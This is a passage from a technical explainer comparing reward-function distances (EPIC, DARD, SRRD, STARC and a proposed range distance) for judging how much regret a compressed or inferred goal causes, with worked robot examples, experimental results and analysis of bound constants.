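SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward source. Its average lead was 3.8 percentage points over EPIC, 3.6 over DARD and 6.4 over the direct comparison. It beat EPIC by a statistically significant margin in 22 cases and DARD in 24. The gains are consistent but mostly modest, and they are in recognising agents, not predicting regret. A reward function could be easy to recognise by features that have no effect on the agent's decisions.

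A smaller test in the paper's appendix is less encouraging. Nyanhongo and colleagues compared differently shaped samples of one learned reward function on a 15 by 15 grid, so the distance should again have been 0. SRRD gave about 0.58 even when the samples included every possible move, and between 0.56 and 0.64 when different policies collected the data. EPIC and DARD were worse, at 0.63 to 0.70. A tester seeing any of these numbers would probably conclude that the two goals had little in common.

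### Other ways to handle missing transitions

A simple improvement is to divide each sum by the number of recorded transitions. In the example with two recorded next states out of eight, the estimate would then remove the state's whole potential instead of a quarter of it. Nyanhongo and colleagues found that this change generally helped all three distances when data were sparse, and that SRRD still did best, especially when coverage was 20 per cent or less.

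Using regression to fill in rewards for the missing transitions helped when rewards were a simple function of the states and actions, but made the distances less accurate when rewards were random or followed a sine curve. It also brings back the problem DARD was meant to avoid, since most of the missing transitions are impossible and their fitted rewards are guesses.

Estimating DARD and SRRD from samples also takes more computation than estimating EPIC. With 100 transitions to compare and 100 state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC needs on the order of 10,000 reward values, while DARD and SRRD can need a million. Nyanhongo and colleagues still consider this preferable to computing the value functions that the STARC distances require.

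Some researchers avoid the problem by limiting what they compare. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of feedback, reports EPIC distances only for environments small enough to list every reward in a table. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses TAC, a score of how similarly two reward functions rank whole runs. Real runs contain only possible transitions, so the score never depends on impossible ones. But shaping can distort the score when runs start in different states, as it does with episode return correlation.

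EPIC is also still used on narrow samples. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* computes it from 1,024 transitions generated by a competent policy, with 128 samples for the averages. Across two sets of robot tasks, the distance from the benchmark's reference reward had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08 and +0.08). Impossible transitions could be one reason. Others could be that the sample leaves out most of what an incompetent policy does, and that a reward function can produce good behaviour without resembling the reference.

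### Accuracy now or protection later

Wulfe and colleagues point out that EPIC's use of impossible transitions is useful when the dynamics change. A transition that is impossible now may then become possible, and two reward functions that disagree about it could lead to different behaviour. DARD gives up this advantage in return for more reliable comparisons in the current environment. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between testing and use.

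The better choice of distance for a compressed goal depends partly on where the rewards come from. If a designer wrote both the full and compressed goals as explicit rules, the rewards for impossible transitions may be just as meaningful as the rest, so there is less reason to avoid them. If the compressed goal is a small neural network trained to imitate the full one, its values for those transitions are probably unreliable, and DARD or SRRD is likely to better indicate how an agent pursuing it will behave in the current environment.

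Suppose a locked door keeps an office robot away from the stairs, and its compressed goal omits the original goal's penalty for driving down them. The two goals agree on the transitions the robot can make, so the DARD distance between them will be at or near zero, which is correct as long as the door stays locked. If EPIC's samples include the stairs, the EPIC distance will include the missing penalty and overstate the current loss. If someone unlocks the door, the designer has to recompute DARD with the new dynamics before the robot next goes out.

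## STARC: distances that bound regret from above and below

EPIC, DARD and SRRD remove potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, so they can assign a small distance to two goals that disagree completely if the rewards include large terms that average out. STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove both. Skalse and colleagues proved that every distance in the family is sound and complete, meaning that it bounds the worst normalised regret from above and below, up to constants. But the user has to specify the environment's dynamics first, because S′-redistribution depends on them.

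### Three choices

A STARC distance combines a canonicalisation, a norm and a metric. The canonicalisation c must be a linear map, and it replaces each reward function R with a standard representative c(R). R and c(R) may differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and two reward functions must have the same representative exactly when they differ only in those ways.

The norm n measures the size of the representative, and dividing by it removes differences in scale:

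s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

If R gives every policy the same return, c(R) and s(R) are both zero everywhere. Common norms are L2 (the square root of the sum of squares), L1 (the sum of absolute values) and L∞ (the largest absolute value). Skalse and colleagues show that the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, max J − min J, is also a norm on the canonical rewards.

The distance is then d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)). The metric m can be any norm of the difference between the two standardised functions, or any other metric that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between them.

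### Value-Adjusted Levelling

In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues use a canonicalisation called Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. The user picks any policy π and keeps it for every reward function. If V(s) is the expected return under R from starting in state s and following π, then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state after action a in state s. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution, and every next state s′ gets the same canonical reward.

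The two V terms cancel any shaping. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers the expected return from state s by Φ(s), whatever the policy, so V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s). Inside the average, the formula becomes

[R + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(S′) − Φ(S′)] = R − V(s) + γV(S′),

which no longer contains Φ.

The canonical reward is how much more an agent gains by taking action a once and then following π than by following π from the start. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage of the action.

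For the can-collecting robot, we can use always waiting as the fixed policy. The robot then earns 1 per step, so V is 10 in both states under the true goal and both compressed goals. Each canonical reward is therefore the action's expected reward plus 0.9 × 10 minus 10, which equals the expected reward minus 1.

| Battery and action | True goal | Penalty omitted | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
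| High, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, search | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Low, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, recharge | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first column has an L2 norm of √(1 + 2.25 + 1) = 2.06, and the second has a norm of √2 = 1.41. Dividing each column by its norm leaves an L2 distance of 0.79 between them. Halving this distance keeps the result between 0 and 1 and puts the goal without the penalty 0.40 from the true goal. The same calculation gives a distance of 0.24 for the signs-only goal.

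VAL also corrects EPIC's errors, both where its distance is too small and where it is too large. In the earlier lever example, averaging removes the coin payments that hid the disagreement between the two goals. If the fixed policy pulls each lever half the time, the canonical rewards are 0.5 and −0.5 under one goal and −0.5 and 0.5 under the other. The distance is therefore 1, the maximum, whereas EPIC gave 0.005. For the two equivalent functions that swap the amounts for staying and moving, one canonical reward is a positive multiple of the other, so the distance is 0, whereas EPIC gave 0.36.

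### The smallest representative

Another canonicalisation picks the reward function with the smallest L2 norm among all those that shaping and redistribution can produce from R. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is exactly one. The functions that can be produced from R form a flat set, like a line or plane but with more dimensions, which has a single point closest to zero under the L2 norm. Under the L1 norm, several functions can tie for the smallest.

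One finds the smallest representative by spreading each action's expected reward over the possible next states in proportion to their probabilities, and then choosing the potential by least squares, with one unknown per state. The robot has two states, so this takes two equations. Skalse and colleagues left this version out of their experiments because it needed too much computation there, and they consider it more useful for theory. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) combines it with the L2 norm and half the L2 distance, and uses the result as its standard distance.

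### Zero distance, soundness and completeness

If there are finitely many states and actions and every state is reachable, every STARC distance is a pseudometric. The policy-ordering theorem implies that the distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

The proof of soundness compares the standardised rewards of the true and compressed goals. If no entry differs by more than δ, then no policy's return differs by more than δ / (1 − γ). So if the compressed goal gives π₂ at least as high a return as π₁, moving from π₁ to π₂ can lower the standardised true return by at most 2δ / (1 − γ), because each policy contributes an error of at most δ / (1 − γ).

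To return to the original scale, the proof multiplies by n(c(R₁)), the size of the true goal's representative. On a finite-dimensional space, any two norms are within constant factors of each other. Because the range of achievable returns, max J₁ − min J₁, is a norm on the canonical rewards, n(c(R₁)) is at most a constant times that range, which gives the bound that soundness requires. This last step fails for EPIC's canonical rewards, because terms such as the coin payments make the rewards larger without increasing the range.

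### Equal up to constant factors

Two distances d and d′ are bilipschitz equivalent if there are positive constants ℓ and u such that, for every pair of reward functions,

ℓ · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ d′(R₁, R₂) ≤ u · d(R₁, R₂).

Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances that are both sound and complete are equivalent up to constant factors. The worst normalised regret is at least L · d because d is complete, and at most U′ · d′ because d′ is sound, so d is at most (U′/L) · d′. Swapping the two distances gives the other inequality. Any future distance that is sound and complete in the same environment must therefore agree with STARC up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

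That conclusion is too strong for someone choosing between compressed goals. If two distances are bilipschitz equivalent, they are zero for the same pairs of reward functions and shrink towards zero together, but they may not give similar values or even rank those pairs in the same order.

A third compressed goal for the robot shows how much the choice can matter. To save memory, it uses a single reward of 2 for both searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one, and leaves everything else unchanged. The table compares three STARC distances with the worst normalised regret over all pairs of policies. All three use the L2 norm and half the L2 distance.

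| Distance from the true goal | Penalty omitted | Signs only | Recharging earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL, fixed policy always waits | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| VAL, fixed policy searches when high, recharges when low | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Smallest L2 representative | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Worst normalised regret | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |

The third goal is the least harmful of the three, but the first version of the distance places it furthest from the true reward function. The other two versions place it by far the closest. All three distances are sound and complete, so the theorems give no reason to prefer one. A designer comparing compressed goals would benefit from calculating more than one version and distrusting any ranking that changes with the version used.

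### Return as a dot product

Occupancy measures, the discounted transition frequencies from the proof of the policy-ordering theorem, give a geometric picture of STARC. A robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low makes 6.897 discounted searches and 3.103 discounted recharges. Its expected return is 6.897 × 2 + 3.103 × 0 = 13.79. In general, the expected return of a policy π is

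J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

where η is the occupancy measure of π. The sum is a dot product between a list of frequencies, which depends on the policy and the environment, and a list of rewards, which depends on the goal.

The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. For the robot, this polytope is a tetrahedron. One corner is the occupancy measure of the policy that always waits. The other three corners belong to policies that always search when the battery is high. When the battery is low, one of these policies always waits, one always searches and one always recharges.

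Within the polytope, each reward function defines a direction in which return rises fastest, and return doesn't change at right angles to it. If two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same direction, they rank all policies the same way. If their directions differ by an angle θ, an agent can change its policy so that its return under R₂ stays the same while its return under R₁ falls.

The proof of completeness measures that fall. The polytope is solid, so a ball of some fixed diameter fits inside it. For angles up to 90 degrees, the ball has two opposite points with the same return under R₂, whose returns under R₁ differ by

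diameter × length of R₁'s projection × sin θ.

The projection is the part of the reward function that lies parallel to the polytope. The rest is at right angles to every possible change in occupancy, so it can't affect any comparison between policies. When the angle exceeds 90 degrees, the loss is even larger, because an agent can move in the direction opposite to R₁ and gain under R₂.

Skalse's thesis lists this projection as a further canonicalisation, but it is the same map as the smallest L2 representative, since both remove exactly the part of a reward function that makes no difference. With this projection, half the L2 distance equals sin(θ/2). The goal without the penalty is at 128 degrees to the true goal, the signs-only goal is at 72 degrees, and the goal that rewards recharging is at 10 degrees. VAL usually projects at a slant, which stretches some differences and shrinks others,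 so its distances change with the fixed policy. Even the angle doesn't determine regret exactly, because regret also depends on the shape of the polytope.

#### A typical distance

Under Skalse and Abate's formula for the standard STARC distance, two reward functions at right angles are sin 45° ≈ 0.71 apart, the same as EPIC's value for uncorrelated rewards. But Skalse and Abate say this distance is about 0.5, and that almost all pairs of reward functions are about that far apart. In their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, or to a comparison between a reward function that distinguishes between policies and one that doesn't.

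Most random pairs of rewards are close to 0.71 apart. With 32 states and 4 actions, canonical rewards have 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions, and random directions in 96 dimensions are nearly at right angles. If every reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution, about two thirds of pairs should be between 0.67 and 0.74 apart. A compressed goal at a distance of 0.6 from the original may therefore be only a little better than a goal chosen at random.

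### Experiments in random environments

The correlations with regret quoted earlier for EPIC and DARD come from an experiment in 192 random environments with a discount of 0.95, where each action could lead to about five next states on average. Two random reward functions would nearly always be far apart, so Skalse and colleagues used intermediate functions to get close pairs as well. For each of 16 random pairs per environment, they moved from the first function to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first function with the result of every step, which produced the 49,152 pairs.

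The experiments compared regret with 222 combinations of a canonicalisation, a norm and a metric. The table gives the correlation with regret for some of them. "VAL, shaping only" leaves out the average over next states, so it removes shaping but not redistribution and is not a STARC distance. The last column uses the L2 distance without first dividing by a norm.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norm, L2 distance | L1 norm, L1 distance | Best combination | No division |
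|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.125 |
| VAL, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | 0.123 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.146 |

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric, and 8 of the 10 best measures used VAL. VAL was also the most dependable, with a correlation that never fell below 0.70 when the rewards were divided by a norm, whereas EPIC's canonicalisation fell to 0.052 with one combination of L∞ norms. Skipping the division lowered the correlation more than skipping canonicalisation did.

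The results support the theory less clearly than comparing 0.856 with 0.778 suggests. The shaping-only version has the highest correlation, 0.876, and DARD's best combination also beats VAL with L2. Both use a metric that weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't count and unlikely ones count little. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution.

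The regret in this experiment also differs from the regret in the theorems. Skalse and colleagues measured only the loss between optimal policies, and averaged the loss from following R₂ instead of R₁ with the loss from following R₁ instead of R₂. The theorems concern the worst loss over all pairs of policies. A distance could track that worst loss closely and still correlate imperfectly with this average, so the correlation of 0.856 may understate how well STARC tracks the worst loss.

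### Reacher

The second experiment used Reacher, the simulated robot arm from the DARD experiments, which has continuous states and actions. Skalse and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V for a policy that acts at random, and estimated the norm and the distance from samples. They did not halve the L2 distance here, so distances range from 0 to 2, and two functions at right angles are 1.41 apart.

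| Reward function compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.897 | 0 |
| True reward plus a smaller reward for nearing a second target | 1.257 | not known |
| Random | 1.378 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 | 2 |

The order is right, but the first number is badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise. The estimate adds up absolute differences, so every error increases the distance instead of cancelling out.

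That explains why an equivalent reward function came out at 0.897 instead of 0, but not why the negative came out at 1.706 instead of 2. Independent errors in the two estimated canonical rewards would explain both, because they pull the correlation towards 0 and the distance towards 1.41, from above as well as below. An estimate of 0.897 for an equivalent function implies that noise cut the correlation from 1 to about 0.6. The same cut would put the negative at about 1.79, close to the reported 1.706.

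Skalse and colleagues say that the errors are not a fundamental problem for ranking reward functions. However, a designer who put 0.897 into a regret bound would get a large possible loss for a goal that loses nothing, so the errors are a serious problem for bounding regret. Comparing the true reward with a shaped copy of itself gives a rough idea of the error, because any distance above zero must come from the estimation.

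### Inferring goals under slightly wrong assumptions

Skalse and Abate used their standard distance to study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's goal leads to its actions. In one common model, the agent acts optimally. In another, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of each action grows exponentially with its value, so the agent usually picks good actions but makes mistakes. In a third, maximal causal entropy, the agent trades some return for more random behaviour.

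No such model describes people exactly, so Skalse and Abate asked how far the inferred goal can be from the true one when the model is slightly wrong. They call a model ε-robust to a given error if the inferred goal is always within distance ε of the true goal, both when the model has that error and when it is correct.

The Boltzmann model has a temperature parameter that sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. An error in this parameter does no harm, because the observer still infers the right goal multiplied by a positive number, which is at distance 0 from the right goal. An error in the corresponding parameter of the entropy model is equally harmless.

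#### The wrong discount

An arbitrarily small error in the discount can ruin the inference. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or stop on the way, and discounts the future at 0.90. Two possible goals differ only on the route with the stop, where the second goal gives 180 points more for the first leg and 200 points less for the second leg. The changes cancel, because 180 − 0.90 × 200 = 0. The person behaves the same way under both goals, so no amount of observation can tell them apart.

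At a discount of 0.91 the changes no longer cancel, because 180 − 0.91 × 200 = −2. If the stop is worth 1 point more than the direct route under the first goal, it is worth 1 point less under the second. With changes of 180,000 and 200,000, the same small error in the discount would produce a difference of 2,000 points.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in every environment where actions affect what happens next. If a model is unaffected by potential shaping, as all three common models are, then even a tiny error in the discount means that the distance between the inferred and true goals can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 because two goals that are almost 1 apart can be indistinguishable from behaviour, and by the triangle inequality, any answer the observer gives must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

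#### The wrong dynamics

The same result holds for errors in the dynamics, even if they affect only one action in one state. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent that leaves a grid on one side reappears on the opposite side. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right, each with probability one third.

Suppose one goal gives 1 point for any of these three moves, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. If moves to the left earn the opposite amounts and straight vertical moves earn nothing, the two goals are equivalent on the slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, the agent never moves diagonally. The first goal then rewards going right and the second rewards going left, so the distance between them rises from 0 to 1.

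#### Slightly wrong observations

An observer with the right discount and dynamics may still have an imperfect record of the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, as it does in the Boltzmann and entropy models, then no limit on the error in the observed policy, however small, guarantees a distance below 1. The tiny reward functions described earlier, which are close together but rank policies in opposite orders, produce nearly the same behaviour.

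Ruling out tiny reward functions doesn't help, because adding the same large potential shaping to both functions makes them large. They stay close in L2 and still rank policies in opposite order.

#### How much this matters

These worst-case results rely on reward functions with huge entries that almost cancel, and few people have such goals. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible goals, for example to simple ones, might avoid some of the failures, provided the true goal is still in the set. They still conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people's preferences will be very difficult.

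A designer who compresses a known goal doesn't have to infer it, but can run into the same instability. The equivalent reward function that takes the least memory may contain large rewards that cancel only under the assumed discount and dynamics. A small error in either assumption can change which policies the agent prefers. If several equivalent versions fit in memory, the ones with small rewards are safer.

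### Objections to STARC

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to VAL's use of value functions, but these take less computation than one might expect. Skalse and colleagues point out that VAL only evaluates one fixed policy, without searching for a better one. In a small environment, this means solving one linear equation per state. In a large one, it means training a network to predict the returns of an agent, such as one that acts at random. This is much easier than training an agent to act well, as the rollout method requires.

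Even less computation is needed when many compressed goals are weighted sums of the same features. V is linear in the reward, so a designer can estimate one value function per feature and combine them for any set of weights. The results in Reacher suggest that accuracy is a bigger problem than computation, at least when a network has to learn V closely enough to cancel a large potential.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest calculating V in a separate environment where this is easy. As stated, this removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, because rewards that average out under one environment's dynamics may not average out under another's. Calculating V from rewards already averaged under the real dynamics would solve the problem.

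The theorems are also limited to finitely many states and actions. The proofs use the fact that all norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, which does not hold in infinitely many dimensions. A tester can still estimate a STARC distance for a continuous task, as in Reacher, but no theorem then connects that distance to regret.

The dependence on a single environment is harder to avoid. Skalse and colleagues don't consider it a meaningful limitation, because VAL needs only samples from the environment, and a tester can draw them from wherever the agent will be used. This works if the tester knows which environment that will be. For the robot that stores an average of −0.5 for searching on a low battery, the distance between its stored goal and the true goal is 0 until the office installs the better battery. The distance is then 0.55 under VAL with always waiting as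 the fixed policy.

If the agent might face any of several known environments, a designer can calculate the distance in each and use the largest. If the largest distance is small, regret is bounded in every environment, though the constant differs between them. The maximum is generally no longer complete in any one environment, so it may reject a compressed goal that would have been harmless in the environment the agent actually faces.

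## How large the guaranteed loss can be at a given distance

The usefulness of a bound that holds "up to a constant" depends on the size of the constant. With a constant of 10, a distance of 0.01 limits the normalised regret to 10 per cent, but with a constant of 1,000, the same distance doesn't rule out a total loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has such a constant, though they don't calculate it. EPIC's theorem is the easiest to test because it gives an explicit number.

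### EPIC with 100 states

Suppose an environment has 100 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.99, and the tester uses uniform coverage. If an optimal policy is certain to make some particular transition at some step, K is 100² × 4 = 40,000. The factor 16K / (1 − γ) in EPIC's bound is then 16 × 40,000 × 100 = 64 million.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 100. With a reward norm of about 1, EPIC's bound is below 100 only if the distance is below 100 / 64,000,000, or about 1.6 millionths. This requires a correlation above 0.999999999995 between the canonical rewards. When Gleave and colleagues compared the true PointMaze reward with itself, they estimated distances of 0.00004 to 0.00006 instead of 0, so sampling error alone was 25 to 40 times this threshold.

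A lower discount doesn't raise the threshold, because it reduces the bound and the largest possible return by the same factor. If each move has only one possible result, only 400 transitions are possible. Spreading the coverage over those alone would reduce K to 400 and raise the threshold to about 0.00016, although the proof would need repair for such coverage, as explained earlier. K can never be less than 1, so the threshold can never exceed 0.0625. SRRD's bound has twice the constant, so its threshold is half as large.

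For comparison, the reward function that Gleave and colleagues learned by regression led to almost no loss in PointMaze at distances of 0.026 to 0.036. Reward functions that work well in practice can therefore be much too far from the true one for the theorem to guarantee anything about them. The theorem does show that regret goes to zero as the distance goes to zero, if coverage is adequate.

### More outcomes, weaker guarantees

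The constant is this large partly because of the distance itself, though the proof may also be loose. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among n outcomes. One outcome has a true utility of −1, and the true utilities of the others are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The approximation scores the −1 outcome at 1.1 and all the others correctly. An agent that optimises the approximation picks the worst outcome, so its normalised regret is 1.

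The Pearson distance between the two lists of utilities is about 0.114 with 1,000 outcomes and 0.0036 with a million. Even a small planning problem can have a million outcomes, since a robot planning ten moves, each in one of four directions, has 1,048,576 possible plans. For large n the distance is roughly 3.64/√n, because the single error's share of the variance is proportional to 1/n and the distance formula takes a square root. Any valid constant must be at least 1 divided by the distance, which is 8.8 for 1,000 outcomes and 275 for a million.

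The constant grows no faster than √n. To see why, shift each list to have mean 0 and scale it so that its squares add up to 1. The Pearson distance d is then half the L2 distance between the lists. If the approximation ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the loss on this scale is at most 2d times the L2 distance between the two policies' lists of probabilities, which is at most √2. The range of the true utilities on this scale is at least 2/√n. Dividing the loss by the range gives

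normalised regret ≤ √(2n) × d.

Soundness doesn't prevent this growth. In a one-off choice, shaping can only add a constant and there is nothing to redistribute, so EPIC with uniform coverage and the STARC distance based on the smallest L2 representative both equal the Pearson distance. That distance is sound for every n, but the constant in its bound is different for each n.

Other norms behave differently. The table shows the results for three of them on the same example. Each distance is half the norm of the difference between the two lists, after subtracting the mean from each list and dividing the result by its norm.

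| Norm | Distance, 1,000 outcomes | Distance, 1,000,000 outcomes | Growth of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.008 | 0.000008 | In proportion to n |
| L2 | 0.114 | 0.0036 | In proportion to √n |
| L∞ | 1 | 1 | None |

The L∞ norm depends only on the largest entry, so correct entries can't dilute an error. With this norm, the normalised regret in a one-off choice is at most 4d at distance d, however many outcomes there are.

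### Constants in longer tasks

In a longer task, the constant also depends on how long errors can accumulate and how hard it is to reach each state. The STARC proof gives a factor of 2/(1 − γ) for accumulated errors under the L∞ norm. It then requires a bound on the size of the canonical rewards relative to the range of achievable returns.

For VAL, this limit is easy to derive because a canonical reward is the advantage of one action over the fixed policy. An agent can go to any reachable state and either take that action or not. The range of returns is therefore at least the size of the canonical reward, discounted by the time it takes to reach the state.

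Suppose the 100-state environment has a fixed start state and deterministic transitions. Reaching any accessible state then takes at most 99 steps, and 0.99⁹⁹ is about 0.37, so no canonical reward is more than 2.7 times the range. Multiplying this factor by 2/(1 − γ) = 200 gives a constant of about 541. An L∞ distance below 0.0018 therefore rules out losing the whole range.

There are 400 combinations of state and action, so the same argument adds a factor of √400 = 20 for the L2 norm and 400 for the L1 norm. The distance must then be below about 0.00009 for L2 or 0.000005 for L1. These constants are sufficient but may not be the smallest possible. Skalse and colleagues note that tighter ones can be calculated for particular distances.

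### A distance with a constant of 1

The constants above come from converting between the size of reward entries and the range of returns. Measuring everything by the range of returns avoids the conversion. Write range(R) for max J − min J under R. If both reward functions distinguish between policies, define the range distance as

D(R₁, R₂) = range( R₁/range(R₁) − R₂/range(R₂) ).

Let G₁ and G₂ be the expected returns under the two scaled reward functions, and let Δ(π) = G₁(π) − G₂(π). If the compressed goal ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then:

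1. G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) = Δ(π₁) − Δ(π₂) + [G₂(π₁) − G₂(π₂)].
2. The bracket is zero or negative, so the left-hand side is at most Δ(π₁) − Δ(π₂).
3. That is at most max Δ − min Δ, which is D(R₁, R₂).

The left-hand side of the first line is the normalised regret, so the constant is 1. The number of states, the number of actions and the discount do not appear.

The range distance belongs to the STARC family. Because the range is a norm on canonical rewards, it can both set their scale and serve as the metric that compares the scaled rewards. Shaping and S′-redistribution never change a range, so the distance can be calculated without the canonical rewards. If one goal rates all policies equally, its scaled version is zero everywhere. Its distance from any goal that distinguishes between policies is 1, and acting on it can lose the other goal's whole range, so no constant below 1 would work.

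In the example with n outcomes, scaling halves the true utilities and divides the approximate ones by 1.1. The difference between them is −1.5 for the misjudged outcome and between −0.41 and 0 for all the others. The range distance is therefore 1.5, and the regret is 1, whether there are a thousand outcomes or a million. In the earlier example with two levers and large coin payments, where the EPIC distance was 0.005, the range distance is 2, its maximum.

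#### A lower bound of one half

The range distance also limits how far the bound can overstate the loss. Suppose the scaled returns are shifted so that each runs from 0 to 1, r is the worst normalised regret over all pairs of policies, and π is any policy with a return of t under the compressed goal.

An agent that follows the truly best policy with probability t, and otherwise follows the policy that is worst under the compressed goal, has a true return of at least t and a return under the compressed goal of at most t. Under the compressed goal, π therefore does at least as well as this mixture, so the true return of π is at least t − r. By the same argument, a mixture of the policy that is best under the compressed goal and the truly worst policy shows that the true return of π is at most t + r.

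The two scaled returns therefore never differ by more than r in either direction, and the range of their difference is at most 2r. Together with the upper bound, this gives

D/2 ≤ worst normalised regret ≤ D.

These constants are the same in every finite environment. The can-collecting robot's three compressed goals fit the inequality:

| Compressed goal | Half the range distance | Worst normalised regret | Range distance |
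|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty omitted | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Signs only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Recharging earns 2 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The range distance ranks the three goals in the same order as the regret does. VAL, with always waiting as the fixed policy, ranked the least harmful goal as the worst. However, a factor of two is loose enough that the range distance could put two goals with similar regrets in the wrong order.

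### The cost of planning

Computing each range requires solving two planning problems, one to find the best policy and one to find the worst. The true goal's range only has to be computed once. Each compressed goal adds four problems, two for its own scale and two for its difference from the true goal, so comparing 100 compressed goals with the true one takes 402. A computer can solve these exactly in a small environment, but in a large one each could require training an agent, which reward distances were supposed to make unnecessary.

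Anyone who can solve these problems can also calculate the worst regret itself. The three-line proof never uses the scale of R₂, so it works for any multiple b of the compressed goal, including b = 0. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best choice of b makes the bound exact:

worst normalised regret = min over b ≥ 0 of range(R₁ − bR₂) / range(R₁).

For the signs-only goal, the minimum is at b ≈ 1 if R₁ and R₂ keep their original scales, and it gives the 0.89 in the table. The range distance instead fixes b by giving both goals the same range. The result can be up to twice the minimum, but the range distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

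Imperfect planning is a more serious problem, because if a trained agent doesn't find the policy on which the two goals differ most, the estimated distance is too small and the guarantee fails. A safer estimate is the upper bound 2δ/(1 − γ) on the range distance, where δ is the largest entry in the difference between the scaled canonical rewards, though this bound may be far above the true value.

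#### Guarantees that need less planning

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use a related distance for tasks with a fixed number of steps. For each policy and time step, they average the absolute difference in expected future return over the states the policy visits, then take the largest average. This distance does not rescale the rewards, so it limits absolute loss. Potential shaping can change the distance.

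A small difference on just one good policy can also be enough to bound the loss. In the simplest case, if the compressed goal never gives more reward than the true goal, and it underestimates the return of a policy that is optimal for the true goal by at most ε, then optimising the compressed goal loses at most ε. For example, in a task of 50 steps, optimising rewards rounded down to the nearest tenth would lose at most 5 points.

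Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the condition that no reward is too high is essential. It excludes the approximation that scores an outcome worth −1 at 1.1. A designer who knows the true goal can meet this condition by always rounding rewards down, which seems an easy precaution. But the guarantee covers only policies that are optimal or nearly optimal for the compressed goal, so an agent that stops improving early could lose more.

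*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives another bound without a factor for the number of states. The bound uses differences in optimal Q-values, the returns from taking a given action and acting optimally afterwards. In a task of H steps, the loss from optimising the wrong reward function is at most 2H times the largest difference in these values. With 100 steps and a largest difference of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 points. Calculating the Q-values requires planning, and the bound is small only if the differences are small in every state. Zhao and colleagues object that this requirement includes states no policy can visit.

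### Guarantees and average correlation

In Skalse and colleagues' experiment on random environments, the L1, L2 and L∞ norms used with VAL ranked in the reverse order of their worst-case guarantees. The L1 and L2 versions reached the correlations of 0.873 and 0.856 given earlier, but the L∞ version reached only 0.756, less than standard EPIC. The experiment did not include the range norm.

The environments were small, so an error in one entry could not be diluted as much as in a list of a million. The rewards were random, so few pairs would have agreed almost everywhere and disagreed badly in one place. In such conditions, L1 and L2 probably benefit from averaging over many small differences, while L∞ depends only on the largest difference, even if it hardly affects returns. Scaling by the L2 norm and measuring the difference with L∞ gave a correlation of 0.858, but the L2 scaling brings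 back the growth with √n. In the example with a million outcomes, half of this distance is again 0.0036.

A correlation describes typical pairs and can be high despite a few disastrous exceptions. If 10 of the 49,152 pairs in the experiment had had a distance near zero but total loss, the correlation would hardly have changed. A high correlation may be enough for someone who wants a rough ranking of a few candidates and will test the winner. Relying on it is riskier for a designer who searches millions of compressed goals for the one with the smallest distance, because the search tends to select goals whose distance understates their loss.

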